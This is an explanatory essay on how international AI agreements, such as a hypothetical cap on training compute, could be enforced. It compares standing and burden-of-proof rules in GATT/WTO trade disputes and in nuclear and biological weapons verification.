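# Enforcing international AI agreements: who may bring a case and who must prove harm

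## The choices every enforcement clause makes

A treaty binds the governments that join it, but no world police force enforces it. When one government thinks another has broken the terms, its options depend mostly on the treaty's enforcement clauses, which set out who may complain, how the facts are established and what happens to a party in breach. Some treaties send disputes to a court, others to a committee of officials or a team of inspectors, and many only call for the parties to talk. Agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) will need such clauses if they are to limit anything.

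In a hypothetical treaty, thirty states agree not to let anyone train an AI model with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by running enormous numbers of these steps over data. A cap on the total is called a training threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI development by treaty. Four of them set a strict limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

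Some time later one party, the complainant, suspects another, the respondent, of a secret run above the limit. Its satellites have photographed a new building with far more cooling equipment than its size should need, and a former engineer there has told a journalist about an undeclared model. The respondent answers that the building houses a weather service and refuses access. The run could have taken only about 23 days. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten thousand of them at half that speed do 5 × 10¹⁸ a second and pass 10²⁵ after two million seconds.

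### Who may accuse, and what starts a case

The complainant first needs standing, the legal entitlement to bring a complaint. If the treaty gives standing only to states that a breach has specially affected, a party with no AI industry may be unable to bring a case, even with good photographic evidence. If every party has standing, any of the other twenty-nine parties can file.

The trigger is the act that starts the enforcement procedure. The most familiar trigger is a complaint by a state, but it can also be a private person's petition, a report by the treaty's secretariat, an inspector's finding or a missed deadline. If every party must file a list of its large data centres by 31 January, a missing list can open a case on 1 February without one government accusing another. This helps when governments have diplomatic reasons to keep quiet, because a broad right to bring cases has no effect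 if nobody uses it.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, set out the general rules on breaches by states in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These rules treat whether a state has committed a breach separately from who may hold it to account, so a state can commit a breach that nobody has the right to pursue. Published drafts of an AI treaty already differ on who may act. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) leaves the parties to consult and settle peacefully, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets any party raise a concern and has an Executive Council decide.

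### What someone has to prove

The photographs and the engineer's story in the invented case suggest a breach but do not prove one. The burden of proof determines which side loses on a point that the evidence does not settle. The respondent would therefore win if the complainant bore the burden, but lose on the same evidence if the respondent bore it. Usually the party that makes a claim has to prove it.

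Two devices soften that rule. A prima facie case is enough evidence to succeed unless the other side answers it. If customs records also showed that 10,000 AI chips went to the building, a respondent that stayed silent might lose. A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that follows automatically from a proven fact and stands unless the other side disproves it. The drafters might provide that a party that keeps inspectors out for ten days has exceeded the limit unless it shows otherwise. Judges decide in each case whether the evidence requires an answer, whereas drafters write a presumption into the agreement in advance.

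*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent for treating a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. It adds that a treaty could define the refusal itself as a breach. If a respondent locks inspectors out for ten days, a presumption of violation leads to a finding that it trained a forbidden model. A separate duty to admit inspectors leads to a finding that it kept them out, which is much easier to prove and probably carries a lighter penalty.

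Arguments about "the burden" often conflate different things that someone may have to prove. One is the breach itself, which here means that a training run passed 10²⁵ FLOP. The complainant must also tie the run to the respondent state, because under the International Law Commission's rules a state answers only for conduct that international law attributes to it, and most AI developers are companies. Drafters can make this link easier to prove. The Commission's rules cover omissions as well as actions, so if the treaty obliges each government to prevent over-limit runs on its territory, the complainant doesn't have to show that the government ordered one. How much the complainant must still show about the government's efforts depends on how strictly the drafters word the duty.

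Proving that a breach did harm is a separate task. Some lawyers have held that a state incurs no responsibility until its conduct damages another state, but the Commission found no general rule to that effect. In its view, whether damage matters depends on the obligation. It gives the example of a treaty that requires each party to enact a uniform law. A party that fails to do so is in breach, and no other party has to show a loss. Under Article 3.8 of the World Trade Organization's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (DSU), a breach is normally presumed to be harmful, and the accused member has to rebut the presumption. Harm can still be disputed under this rule. Davies argues in *The DSU Article 3.8 Presumption* that accused states have tended to invoke the presumption to undermine the principle that trade rules protect opportunities to compete.

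The size of the harm matters later, when the complainant seeks a remedy. A WTO member may retaliate only up to the level of its loss, and an arbitrator settles the figure if the other side disputes it. So a complainant can win without proving harm but must still put a figure on its loss before it can retaliate. If the case concerns a model that sits on the respondent's servers and has so far harmed no one, that figure may well be zero, and the complainant could then not retaliate even after a clear finding of breach.

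None of this addresses whether large training runs are dangerous. The parties settled that, rightly or wrongly, when they chose the limit. Baker and colleagues similarly note that inspectors may establish beyond doubt that a run stayed under a limit, but finding out whether the limit deals with the worry behind it takes a separate analysis.

### Who decides, and what follows

Judges, a panel of experts or a council of governments might rule on the complaint. With a council, the voting rule can matter more than the evidence. Suppose a complainant asks a fifteen-member council to send inspectors, and six members vote in favour, five vote against and four abstain. Under an approval vote, where a measure needs a majority to go ahead, the request fails because it is two votes short of eight. Under a blocking vote, where a measure goes ahead unless a majority opposes it, the inspection goes ahead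 because only five members voted against it. The WTO uses an extreme form of the blocking vote. A complainant gets its panel unless the members decide by consensus to refuse one, and the complainant can prevent that consensus by objecting.

The remedy is whatever the treaty prescribes for a breach, such as an order to delete the model or permission for the other parties to raise tariffs. Some measures may come before any finding of breach. When evidence stays ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation of the suspect site and methods more intrusive than the treaty normally allows. In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the suspect switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the inquiry, and the enforcing parties could impose part of a penalty to deter a series of doubtful violations.

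A shutdown may be the only one of these remedies that comes in time to stop a 23-day run, but it also harms an innocent party most. A drafter might require stronger proof for harsher remedies, or allow an early shutdown and provide compensation for a respondent that turns out to have told the truth. Either way, drafters need to settle the rule on proof and the remedy together.

### Why AI strains the usual answers

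The harm that a training threshold is meant to prevent may never happen. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment for policymakers, describes the evidence on risks from the most capable AI systems as uneven. The evidence is now robust for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media. For others, governments face what the report calls an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act on thin evidence or wait and perhaps act too late. Scientists disagree about whether AI could threaten human survival at all. A complainant who had to prove harm from one secret training run would lose almost every case that arose before a catastrophe, and winning after one would do little good.

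Some lawyers would reverse the burden of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law article on states' duty to regulate AI, uses an argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. He argued that the party that creates a danger should bear the burden because it usually holds the information about that danger. The article applies this to AI developers, who would have to understand the threat from their products before putting them on the market. It concedes that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. The Court held in 2010 that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden, so drafters who want it reversed will have to write that into the agreement.

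The argument from information is, if anything, stronger for a suspected run than for the safety of a product. The respondent knows, or can find out, what its own chips were doing at the time, whereas nobody, including its developer, may know whether a new model is safe.

Outsiders mostly cannot detect secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because that much cooling equipment looks unusual on such a small building. At a tenth of that size, the equipment resembles what sits on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but it also assumes that nobody is hiding anything. The two researchers think no one can rule out a deliberately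 concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over two days.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that even after finding a data centre, inspectors would struggle to tell what kind of computation it is running from outward signs such as power use, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to fool them. They describe how the operator could instead demonstrate compliance by keeping a register of what its chips did, letting a verifier check the entries, and showing that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

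A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million hours of H100 time at half speed. A site with 10,000 chips has some 88 million chip-hours in a year, so its operator must account for roughly 94 percent of them to rule out such a run. A country with a million such chips would have to account for more than 99.9 percent if developers can spread one run across many sites, which Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to make easier. The respondent would also have to rule out activity in undeclared buildings, which no register covers. A respondent that has to prove it did nothing anywhere on its territory has a task about as hopeless as that of a complainant that has to prove what happened inside a site it cannot enter.

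Any harm would fall on everyone. Baker and colleagues give as examples easier access to weapons of mass destruction and the loss of human control over AI systems, neither of which would harm one state in particular. A rule that gives standing only to specially affected states could therefore leave no state able to sue. Giving every state standing would solve that legal problem, but governments would still have a reason to leave complaints to others, because all of them would share the benefit of a complaint while only the one that filed it would face the diplomatic consequences. Triggers that don't require a state to complain, such as an inspector's finding or a missed deadline, are most useful in this situation.

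Complaints would most likely be against the United States or China, which most other states could hardly punish without serious harm to themselves. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China had 15 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Either the United States or China could probably win enough support on a council to defeat an approval vote. Trade retaliation by a small complainant would have little effect on either. Restricting the supply of chips might work better, since one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, but only a few governments could do this.

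In September 2026 the two leaders agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement.

Governments have faced parts of this problem before. Since 1947 they have written and revised enforcement rules for trade, weapons, the environment, labour standards and the sanctions on Iran, and states have tested the limits of standing at the International Court of Justice. These regimes can usefully be compared on who could bring a case, who lost when the evidence was inconclusive, whether anyone had to show harm, who could stop a case, what consequences a state in breach actually faced, and which failures led governments to change the rules. The comparison also shows how far each procedure would get in a case about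 a suspected training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a locked building.

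## 1947 to 1994: trade law stops asking for proof of harm

In 1947 twenty-three governments signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), promising to cap their import duties on listed goods and to follow common rules on taxes and quotas. Under Article XXIII, a government could complain if it considered that it was losing a benefit due to it under the agreement, which the text called "nullification or impairment", or that something was impeding one of the agreement's objectives. A breach alone was not enough. Over the next forty years GATT panels, the small groups of officials who heard disputes, made proof of loss a formality when a complainant could prove a breach.

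### Why the drafters wrote about benefits

The wording came from the trade treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, according to a note by the GATT's secretariat, GATT (1989). Governments then negotiated tariff cuts in pairs. A government that cut its duty on foreign fertiliser could cancel the effect by subsidising its own producers, without breaking any promise about duties. Negotiators couldn't list every such measure in advance, so they let a disappointed party complain about the result. Experts at the London economic conference of 1933 recommended a clause that obliged a government to negotiate over any measure that nullified or impaired an object of the treaty, even if the measure didn't break the treaty's terms. Mexico and the United States included a similar clause in their 1942 agreement.

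The GATT's drafters kept the idea and widened it. Under Article XXIII a government could complain of another's failure to carry out its obligations, of any measure "whether or not it conflicts" with the agreement, or of "any other situation". One delegate called this the prize example of "vague and woolly punitive provisions", because it would punish offences that nobody had yet identified. The reply was that the article was meant to restore a balance, not to punish. The negotiators expected to reach a careful balance of interests based on assumptions about the future. If conditions changed and one side lost what it had bargained for, Article XXIII would restore the balance by adjusting that side's obligations.

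On that view, a breach matters because it upsets a bargain, and a breach that harms nobody needs no adjustment. Kim (2007), in *Burden of Proof and the Prima Facie Case*, calls this a "negotiation-oriented approach", a label he takes from the trade lawyer John Jackson. He reads the original article as requiring the complainant to prove its loss as well as the breach. The remedies fitted the same view. The member governments, acting together, could make a recommendation or a ruling, and in serious cases could authorise the complainant to suspend concessions, a form of trade retaliation. By 1979 they had authorised this in only one case.

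### Brazil and Uruguay

In 1949, Brazil was taxing certain imported products at twice the rate for identical domestic goods. Article III of the GATT forbids this by requiring each country to tax imports no more heavily than like domestic products, a rule lawyers call national treatment. Brazil's delegate argued that nobody could allege a breach of Article III without showing damage. In the working party that considered the matter, two other delegates agreed with Brazil and three disagreed.

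The three who disagreed argued that Article III existed to prevent damage, not only to repair it. They added that a lack of imports in a given period did not show that other countries had no interest in selling, because a country might well export if its goods were taxed equally. The working party recorded both positions and made no ruling. As Davies notes, only half the members took the view that later became law, although a 1987 GATT panel cited them as the majority.

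The next step came in 1961, when Uruguay objected to the trade measures of fifteen countries at once. A panel took up the cases the following year. It wrote that a trade measure's existence does not by itself amount to impairment, so a complainant would have to identify the benefits it had lost and explain why it thought so. The panel made an exception for "a clear infringement" of the agreement. In that case the measure would "prima facie" amount to nullification or impairment, and the governments would have to consider whether retaliation was justified. Uruguay could therefore point to the rule a country had broken without describing its own losses. GATT's follow-up *Report of the Panel on Uruguayan Recourse to Article XXIII* lists seven governments, including France, West Germany and Italy, that were then asked to consider removing some of their measures.

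The panel seems to have meant this mainly as a way to simplify the opening of a case, and it put off any decision on retaliation. In 1979 governments adopted an Understanding on dispute settlement, with an annex that described their customary practice and repeated the 1962 formula almost word for word. The annex, reproduced in the WTO's official digest of GATT practice, *Article XXIII Nullification or Impairment*, adds that a breach is "normally" presumed to have an "adverse impact" on other members, and that the accused government has to "rebut the charge". The last words suggested that an accused government could admit the breach and still win by proving that it had hurt no one.

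### Spanish soyabeans and Canadian investors

Two years later a panel went further and treated harm as part of the breach itself, much as Brazil had argued in 1949. Spain limited how much soyabean oil its own market could consume, and the United States, which sold soyabeans to Spain, complained under Article III. The panel held that there could be no violation unless the limits had restricted American soyabean exports. Because the trade figures showed a considerable increase in imports, it found that Spain had broken no rule. Under this reasoning, a complainant in a growing market would rarely have a case.

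A panel's report had no legal standing until the GATT Council, where all the members sat, adopted it. The United States asked the Council only to note this one, and offered to drop its complaint if the ruling were removed from the record. According to the trade historian Robert Hudec, whom Davies cites, 24 delegations spoke at the November 1981 meeting and 21 supported the United States. Some delegates pointed out that imports might have risen faster without the limits, so a rise in imports proved little. The Council did not adopt the report.

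That objection depends on what would have happened otherwise, and panels soon met it again. Canada required many foreign investors to promise to buy Canadian goods, and the United States complained. Canada argued that investors promised only what they had planned to do anyway. To find out whether the promises had cost American exporters anything, the panel would have had to study several thousand differently worded promises and guess what each investor would have bought without one. It declined to do so in its 1984 report, reasoning that a breach "is presumed to have an adverse impact" on other members.

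Another panel that year dealt with Japan's quotas on leather. Japan argued that the quotas alone did not prove any loss, because their effect depended on how it ran them. The panel answered that quotas do harm that does not appear in trade volumes, by raising the cost of doing business and leaving investors uncertain. These cases settled little about whether a government could ever rebut the presumption, but they showed how hard that would be and how much work the presumption saved.

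### Three and a half cents a barrel

In 1986 the United States Congress raised a tax on petroleum to pay for cleaning up hazardous waste, under a programme known as Superfund. GATT's *United States* (1987), the panel's report on the dispute, gives the rates as 8.2 cents a barrel on domestic crude oil and 11.7 cents on imported petroleum. Canada, Mexico and the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union, complained that the higher rate on imports was discrimination that Article III forbids.

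The American lawyers barely contested that. They argued instead that the gap of 3.5 cents was too small to hurt anyone. By their figures, it was about 0.19 percent of the price of oil, which moved by about 30 cents within an average trading day. Imports met only some 29 percent of American demand, so the extra tax raised the average price of all oil by less than 0.06 percent. On the usual estimate that a 1 percent price rise cuts demand by 0.1 percent, Americans would buy about 900 fewer barrels a day out of 16.4 million, worth some $6 million a year. The lawyers said that the 1979 text allowed an accused government to rebut the presumption of harm, and that they had done so.

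The complainants put the additional tax on importers at over $61 million a year, including about $9 million on Canadian oil and $8 million on Mexican oil. They also asked why the United States had set different rates if the difference had no effect, and why it could not easily remove a difference that mattered so little. They quoted the United States' own position on Spanish soyabeans against it.

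The panel refused to look at either set of numbers. It noted that the 1979 text mentioned adverse impact, and rebutting it, only in connection with retaliation, and did not make impact relevant to whether the members should tell a government to withdraw an unlawful measure. It also found no case in the GATT's history in which a government had successfully rebutted the presumption. Although the members had never decided whether rebuttal was possible, the presumption "had in practice operated as an irrefutable presumption".

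The panel also considered, although it did not need to, whether the American evidence would have been enough if rebuttal were allowed. It based its answer on Article III, which guarantees exporters equal conditions of competition but no particular volume of sales. A high tax applied equally to all oil may cut imports far more than a small discriminatory tax, but only the discriminatory tax is a breach. A government that taxes foreign oil at a higher rate therefore takes away the guaranteed benefit, however buyers respond. Later panels and lawyers have described this as protecting competitive opportunities rather than trade volumes.

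The panel supported this by arguing that the loss had no single measure. The United States could comply by raising the domestic rate, lowering the rate on imports or choosing a new rate for both, and each would affect trade differently. There was therefore no single lawful tax to measure the loss against. This shows that the loss has no exact size, but not that it could have been large, since on the American figures any common rate between 8.2 and 11.7 cents would have changed imports very little. The point about equal competition does not depend on this argument.

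As a result, a country could bring a case without having a large share of the market and before any damage had occurred. Australia, whose share of American petroleum imports had not passed 1.1 percent in the previous three years, supported the complaint, arguing that Article III protects small suppliers as well as large ones. Canada and the EEC also challenged a tax on certain imported chemical products that would not begin until 1989. The United States objected that a tax not yet in force could not impair anything. The panel examined the tax anyway, because the law was mandatory and companies were already planning trade and investment around it.

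The United States accepted the findings, but by September 1988 Congress had still not changed the law. SUNS (1988), a Geneva news service, reported that the American government had offered to negotiate compensation while the EEC asked permission to retaliate. The EEC put its damage at $7.5 million. The panel had declined to consider the size of the loss, but it became an issue again once the dispute turned to remedies.

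### Reading Article 3.8

When governments created the WTO, which opened in 1995, they carried the presumption into Article 3.8 of its Dispute Settlement Understanding. The article applies only in "cases where there is an infringement", so the complainant must first establish a breach. The breach is then "considered prima facie to constitute a case of nullification or impairment". There is "normally a presumption" that it has an "adverse impact" on other members, and the accused member has "to rebut the charge".

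Read plainly, the last step of Article 3.8 allows the accused member to prove that its breach did no damage. The 1979 text had a sentence about whether the circumstances justified retaliation directly before the words about adverse impact, and the Superfund panel had relied on that order to confine rebuttal to the remedy. Article 3.8 drops that sentence but keeps the words that allow rebuttal. Kim takes the article as governments' confirmation of established GATT practice, but concedes that it still arguably differs from the Superfund ruling.

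Accused members have continued to argue that economic harm should matter. Turkey, defending restrictions on textile imports, asked a panel to ignore the Superfund ruling and require proof of economic impact. The WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals, gave such members some encouragement in a 2005 case about European sugar subsidies. It wrote that the text suggests a member may rebut the presumption of impairment by showing that its breach had no adverse impact, and it gave trade losses as an obvious example of such impact. The remark did not affect the outcome, because undisputed evidence put the losses for 2002 at $494 million for Brazil and $151 million for Thailand. In 2008 the Appellate Body upheld a finding that the United States had suffered impairment from Europe's banana rules, although the United States exported no bananas to Europe.

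When Davies wrote in 2010, the general view was that no member had ever rebutted the presumption. The panel in the sugar case thought it had found one exception, but the accused member in the case it cited had not broken any rule, so there was no presumption to rebut. Rebuttals fail because of how panels define the benefit. If the benefit is the chance to compete on equal terms, and the breach consists of denying that chance, evidence about sales can never rebut the presumption. A member could rebut it only if "impairment" meant something more than the breach.

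Davies argues that the phrase does mean something more, but at a later stage. When a losing member fails to comply and the winner asks to retaliate, arbitrators must value the impairment by estimating lost trade. The phrase therefore has one sense for deciding whether there is a case and another for deciding how large the penalty may be. He would apply Article 3.8 only at the start of the retaliation stage. The breach would create a presumption that trade had suffered, and the accused member could offer evidence that it had not. If the evidence persuaded the arbitrators, the finding of breach would stand, but the complainant would lose some or all of its right to retaliate.

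He has good textual grounds. "Adverse impact" is an odd name for a loss of opportunity that may never affect a single sale. A member already found in breach can dispute only the remedy. The WTO's agreement on services also supports him, because its clause on ordinary complaints does not mention impairment. A presumption about impairment can hardly operate when a panel decides whether a member has broken the services rules, yet Article 3.8 has to apply at some stage of those disputes.

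Davies's reading conflicts with the practice of the Appellate Body, which has applied the presumption directly after finding a breach. It also departs from the purpose of the 1962 formula, which was to make it easier to start a case. Davies accepts this and proposes splitting the rule in two. One sentence would say that alleging a breach is enough to allege impairment, and the existing words would move to Article 22, on retaliation. The change would be modest in practice, since arbitrators already have to calculate the lost trade and the presumption would not supply the figure. It would mainly stop accused members from spending part of the main hearing on an argument that cannot succeed.

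Under both versions, the complainant must still prove the breach, a rule Kim traces to an assumption that members act in good faith. The complainant must at least identify the measure it objects to, name the obligation and explain how the two conflict. An accused member that relies on an exception, such as the one for measures that protect health, normally must prove that the exception applies.

### Complaints that still depend on harm

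The broad wording of 1947 survives. Under Article 26 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding, a WTO member may still complain about a measure that breaks no rule. Lawyers call this a non-violation complaint. Because there is no breach from which to presume harm, the complainant must provide a "detailed justification".

Chile won the first such finding in 1950. During the war Australia had subsidised both sodium nitrate, which Chile exported, and ammonium sulphate, a competing fertiliser. In 1947 it promised Chile duty-free entry for nitrate, and it later withdrew the subsidy from nitrate alone. A working party agreed that Australia had broken no obligation, but held that Chile had lost a benefit, because the change upset competition between the two products and Chile could not reasonably have expected it during the negotiations. The working party added that Chile would have had a harder case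 if Australia had simply introduced a new subsidy.

The test therefore depends heavily on dates. In 1985 a panel considered European subsidies for canned fruit, which the United States said had undone tariff promises made in 1979. The subsidy for canned peaches already existed when the negotiations ended on 30 June, so the Americans should have allowed for it. The EEC issued the subsidy for canned pears on 24 July, and neither side claimed that the Americans could have foreseen it. The Council never adopted that report. In 1990 a panel applied similar reasoning to European oilseed subsidies, which protected farmers so completely from changes in import prices that the EEC's promise of duty-free entry had no effect on competition. The members adopted that panel's findings.

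Even a successful complainant gets less than one that proves a breach, because the other government does not have to withdraw a lawful measure. The complainant can only seek compensation or permission to retaliate. Few governments have thought such complaints worth bringing. The GATT secretariat counted thirteen that relied on a lawful measure or on "any other situation", out of about 130 complaints between 1948 and 1988.

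The WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures bans a few kinds of subsidy outright, such as payments that depend on exports, and a complainant need not show that these did any damage. Most others are "actionable", meaning that a government may pay them unless they cause adverse effects to other members. Because harm is part of what makes these subsidies unlawful, a complainant must prove it and cannot rely on the presumption in Article 3.8. Drafters of an AI treaty face the same choice. A ban on training above a fixed number of operations would work like the ban on export subsidies, whereas a ban on training runs that endanger other states would require each complainant to prove the danger.

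The drafters of the subsidies agreement tried to make that proof easier. Under Article 6.1, a subsidy was presumed to cause "serious prejudice", one of the adverse effects, if it exceeded 5 percent of the product's value, covered an industry's operating losses, repeatedly covered those of a single company, or forgave a debt to the government. The government paying the subsidy could rebut this presumption by showing that the subsidy had produced none of a list of effects, such as displacing another member's exports or significantly undercutting its prices. About twenty-five years later, the United States, Mexico and Canada wrote another rebuttable presumption into the labour chapter of their trade agreement. Article 6.1 was to expire after a five-year trial unless the members agreed to extend it. They did not, and it lapsed at the end of 1999. A member that challenges an actionable subsidy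 on this ground now has to prove serious prejudice.

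## 1968 to 1997: weapons treaties move from complaints to inspections

Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons never required a complainant to prove that a breach had harmed it, a requirement that trade law took about forty years to drop. A hidden stockpile harms nobody until someone uses it, so negotiators banned the weapons themselves, and a complainant had to show only that another state was making, keeping or testing them. That is still difficult, because the evidence is usually in a guarded building on the accused state's territory. Over three decades, governments tried different ways of getting outsiders into those buildings, but nobody had used the strongest procedure they wrote through at least 2025.

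### Nuclear safeguards: when the inspectors cannot tell

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. Every other party promises not to acquire them and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations, count and inspect its nuclear material under a system called safeguards. The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

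Safeguards exist to catch diversion, which means using nuclear material from a peaceful programme to make weapons. Inspectors can rarely prove it, because plutonium that a plant's books show as missing might be explained by a bomb programme, a leak or a bad measurement. Under the template, inspectors therefore have to detect diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown", so they don't have to find out where the plutonium went. Paragraph 19 also allows the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors to report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

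Under paragraph 19, the Board can report a state solely because the agency is unable to verify that there has been no diversion, so missing evidence counts against the state. If the Board needed proof of diversion, a state could protect itself by hiding its records. According to an IAEA booklet, the Board can also report a state when "technical or other circumstances" prevent verification, so the state need not be at fault.

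In *IAEA safeguards*, the safeguards specialist Carlson (2022) traces this wording to the committee that negotiated the template. Its members doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion, and they wanted the Board to be able to act on a suspicion that remained after inspectors had done what they could. They also wanted to protect states from reports over trivial matters. The Board must therefore weigh how much assurance the inspections have given and allow the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. A state's failure to take that opportunity counts against it.

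The state cannot use arbitration to delay the Board. Paragraph 22 sends most disputes about a safeguards agreement to three arbitrators, but not disputes over the Board's findings under paragraph 19. Under paragraph 18, the Board can also call for any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, and the state must take it without delay even during a dispute.

A similar approach applies when a state fails to declare nuclear material. According to Carlson, the Board presumes that the failure may be part of a diversion strategy, and the state then has to show that it was not. States can succeed, as the cases of South Korea in 2004 and Egypt between 2005 and 2008 show. Both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities, which Carlson attributes to problems such as poor training and regulators who lacked independence. The Board called the breaches serious but did not find either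 state in non-compliance. A state would find it much harder to show that an undeclared uranium enrichment plant was not part of a diversion strategy.

Carlson counts six states that the Board has found in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* lists eight because it includes South Korea and Egypt, whose cases also led to special reports.

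Specialists disagree about how much choice the Board has over whether to report non-compliance. The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance, whereas paragraph 19 says "may". Carlson thinks "may" only confirms that the Board has the power to report without proof of diversion. Findlay, in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, reads it as deliberate flexibility. Findlay's reading fits practice better. Under the Statute, inspectors determine whether a state has complied. Today, however, an inspector's suspicion goes to a section head, then to the head of the safeguards department and the Director General, who decides whether to tell the Board. Any of these officials can try to settle the matter quietly with the state. Findlay found that none of the cases had followed the written process.

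### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first list of nuclear material and said it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste from extracting it, and by July they could not reconcile the samples with each other or with the declared history of the fuel. Findlay puts the initial difference at 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically counted as a discrepancy, and safeguards staff debated at length before telling the Director General.

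According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared, "grams or kilograms", and asked to visit two sites that it believed were connected with nuclear waste. At one of them, officials had already seen a one-storey building, and later information indicated that it had a level below ground. North Korea refused, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency was using information from a third party.

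On 25 February 1993 the Board declared access to the sites essential and urgent, which is the test in paragraph 18. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had denied access, and that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. NTI (2021), an American non-profit organisation, writes that the IAEA discovered in 1992 that North Korea had diverted plutonium. In its own report, the agency didn't say that diversion had occurred, and paragraph 19 didn't require it to prove this.

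The Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council seven weeks after the formal request for access. The UN Security Council (1993) first responded with a statement that its members were "concerned at the situation". In May the Council adopted a resolution that imposed no sanctions, and thirteen years later North Korea tested a nuclear device. The rule on doubt led to a quick finding, but the consequences depended on the Council, where five states can veto a decision.

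### Iraq and the sites nobody declared

Paragraph 19 helps only if the agency has a reason to doubt. In North Korea, the samples provided one. In Iraq, the declared material appeared to be in order, and IAEA staff had regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors acting for the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha.

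Until then most governments had assumed that the agency could check only the material and sites a state declared. The Board re-examined the template and concluded that the IAEA already had the right, and the duty, to verify that a declaration was complete as well as correct. But the agency still lacked some of the powers it needed to do this. In May 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. A state that does so must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve a question, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of past work.

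A state can decline to sign an Additional Protocol or delay bringing it into force. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that the Board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had a protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them, and it was still checking for undeclared material in another 61. For 31 states without a protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful activities.

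The Board does not report all 92 of those states, even though paragraph 19, read literally, would let it. The agency cannot verify that none of them has diverted undeclared material. Carlson argues that the Board cannot treat an unknown purpose as diversion unless the evidence makes diversion more likely than not, although a state's refusal to cooperate can justify a finding without any conclusion about diversion. In practice, somebody must raise a specific doubt before the state has to remove it.

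### Biological weapons: evidence before an investigation

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Under Article VI, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council, and its complaint should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity". Every party must cooperate if the Council then decides to investigate. The complainant must therefore present evidence before anyone has the right to enter the laboratory where that evidence probably is. Even an inspection might not settle the matter, because the convention allows dangerous germs in types and amounts that peaceful work justifies, and the parties decide for themselves which types and amounts those are.

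The Security Council can investigate only with nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, France or Britain. During the negotiations, a proposal that these five give up their veto on investigations failed. The Soviet Union then ran a very large secret biological weapons programme, which Russia's President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. No party ever brought it before the Council, where Moscow could have vetoed an inquiry. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, randomly chosen visits and an independent body to investigate accusations, and negotiations stopped.

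No state used Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention until 2022, 47 years after the convention took effect. The complainant was Russia, which has a veto on the Security Council. In March, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia told the Council that the United States was financing at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine that were experimenting to make plague, anthrax and other diseases more dangerous. The United States denied it, and the UN's disarmament chief said the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Russia sent the US and Ukrainian governments written questions in June. In September, 89 parties discussed the accusations in Geneva without agreeing on an outcome.

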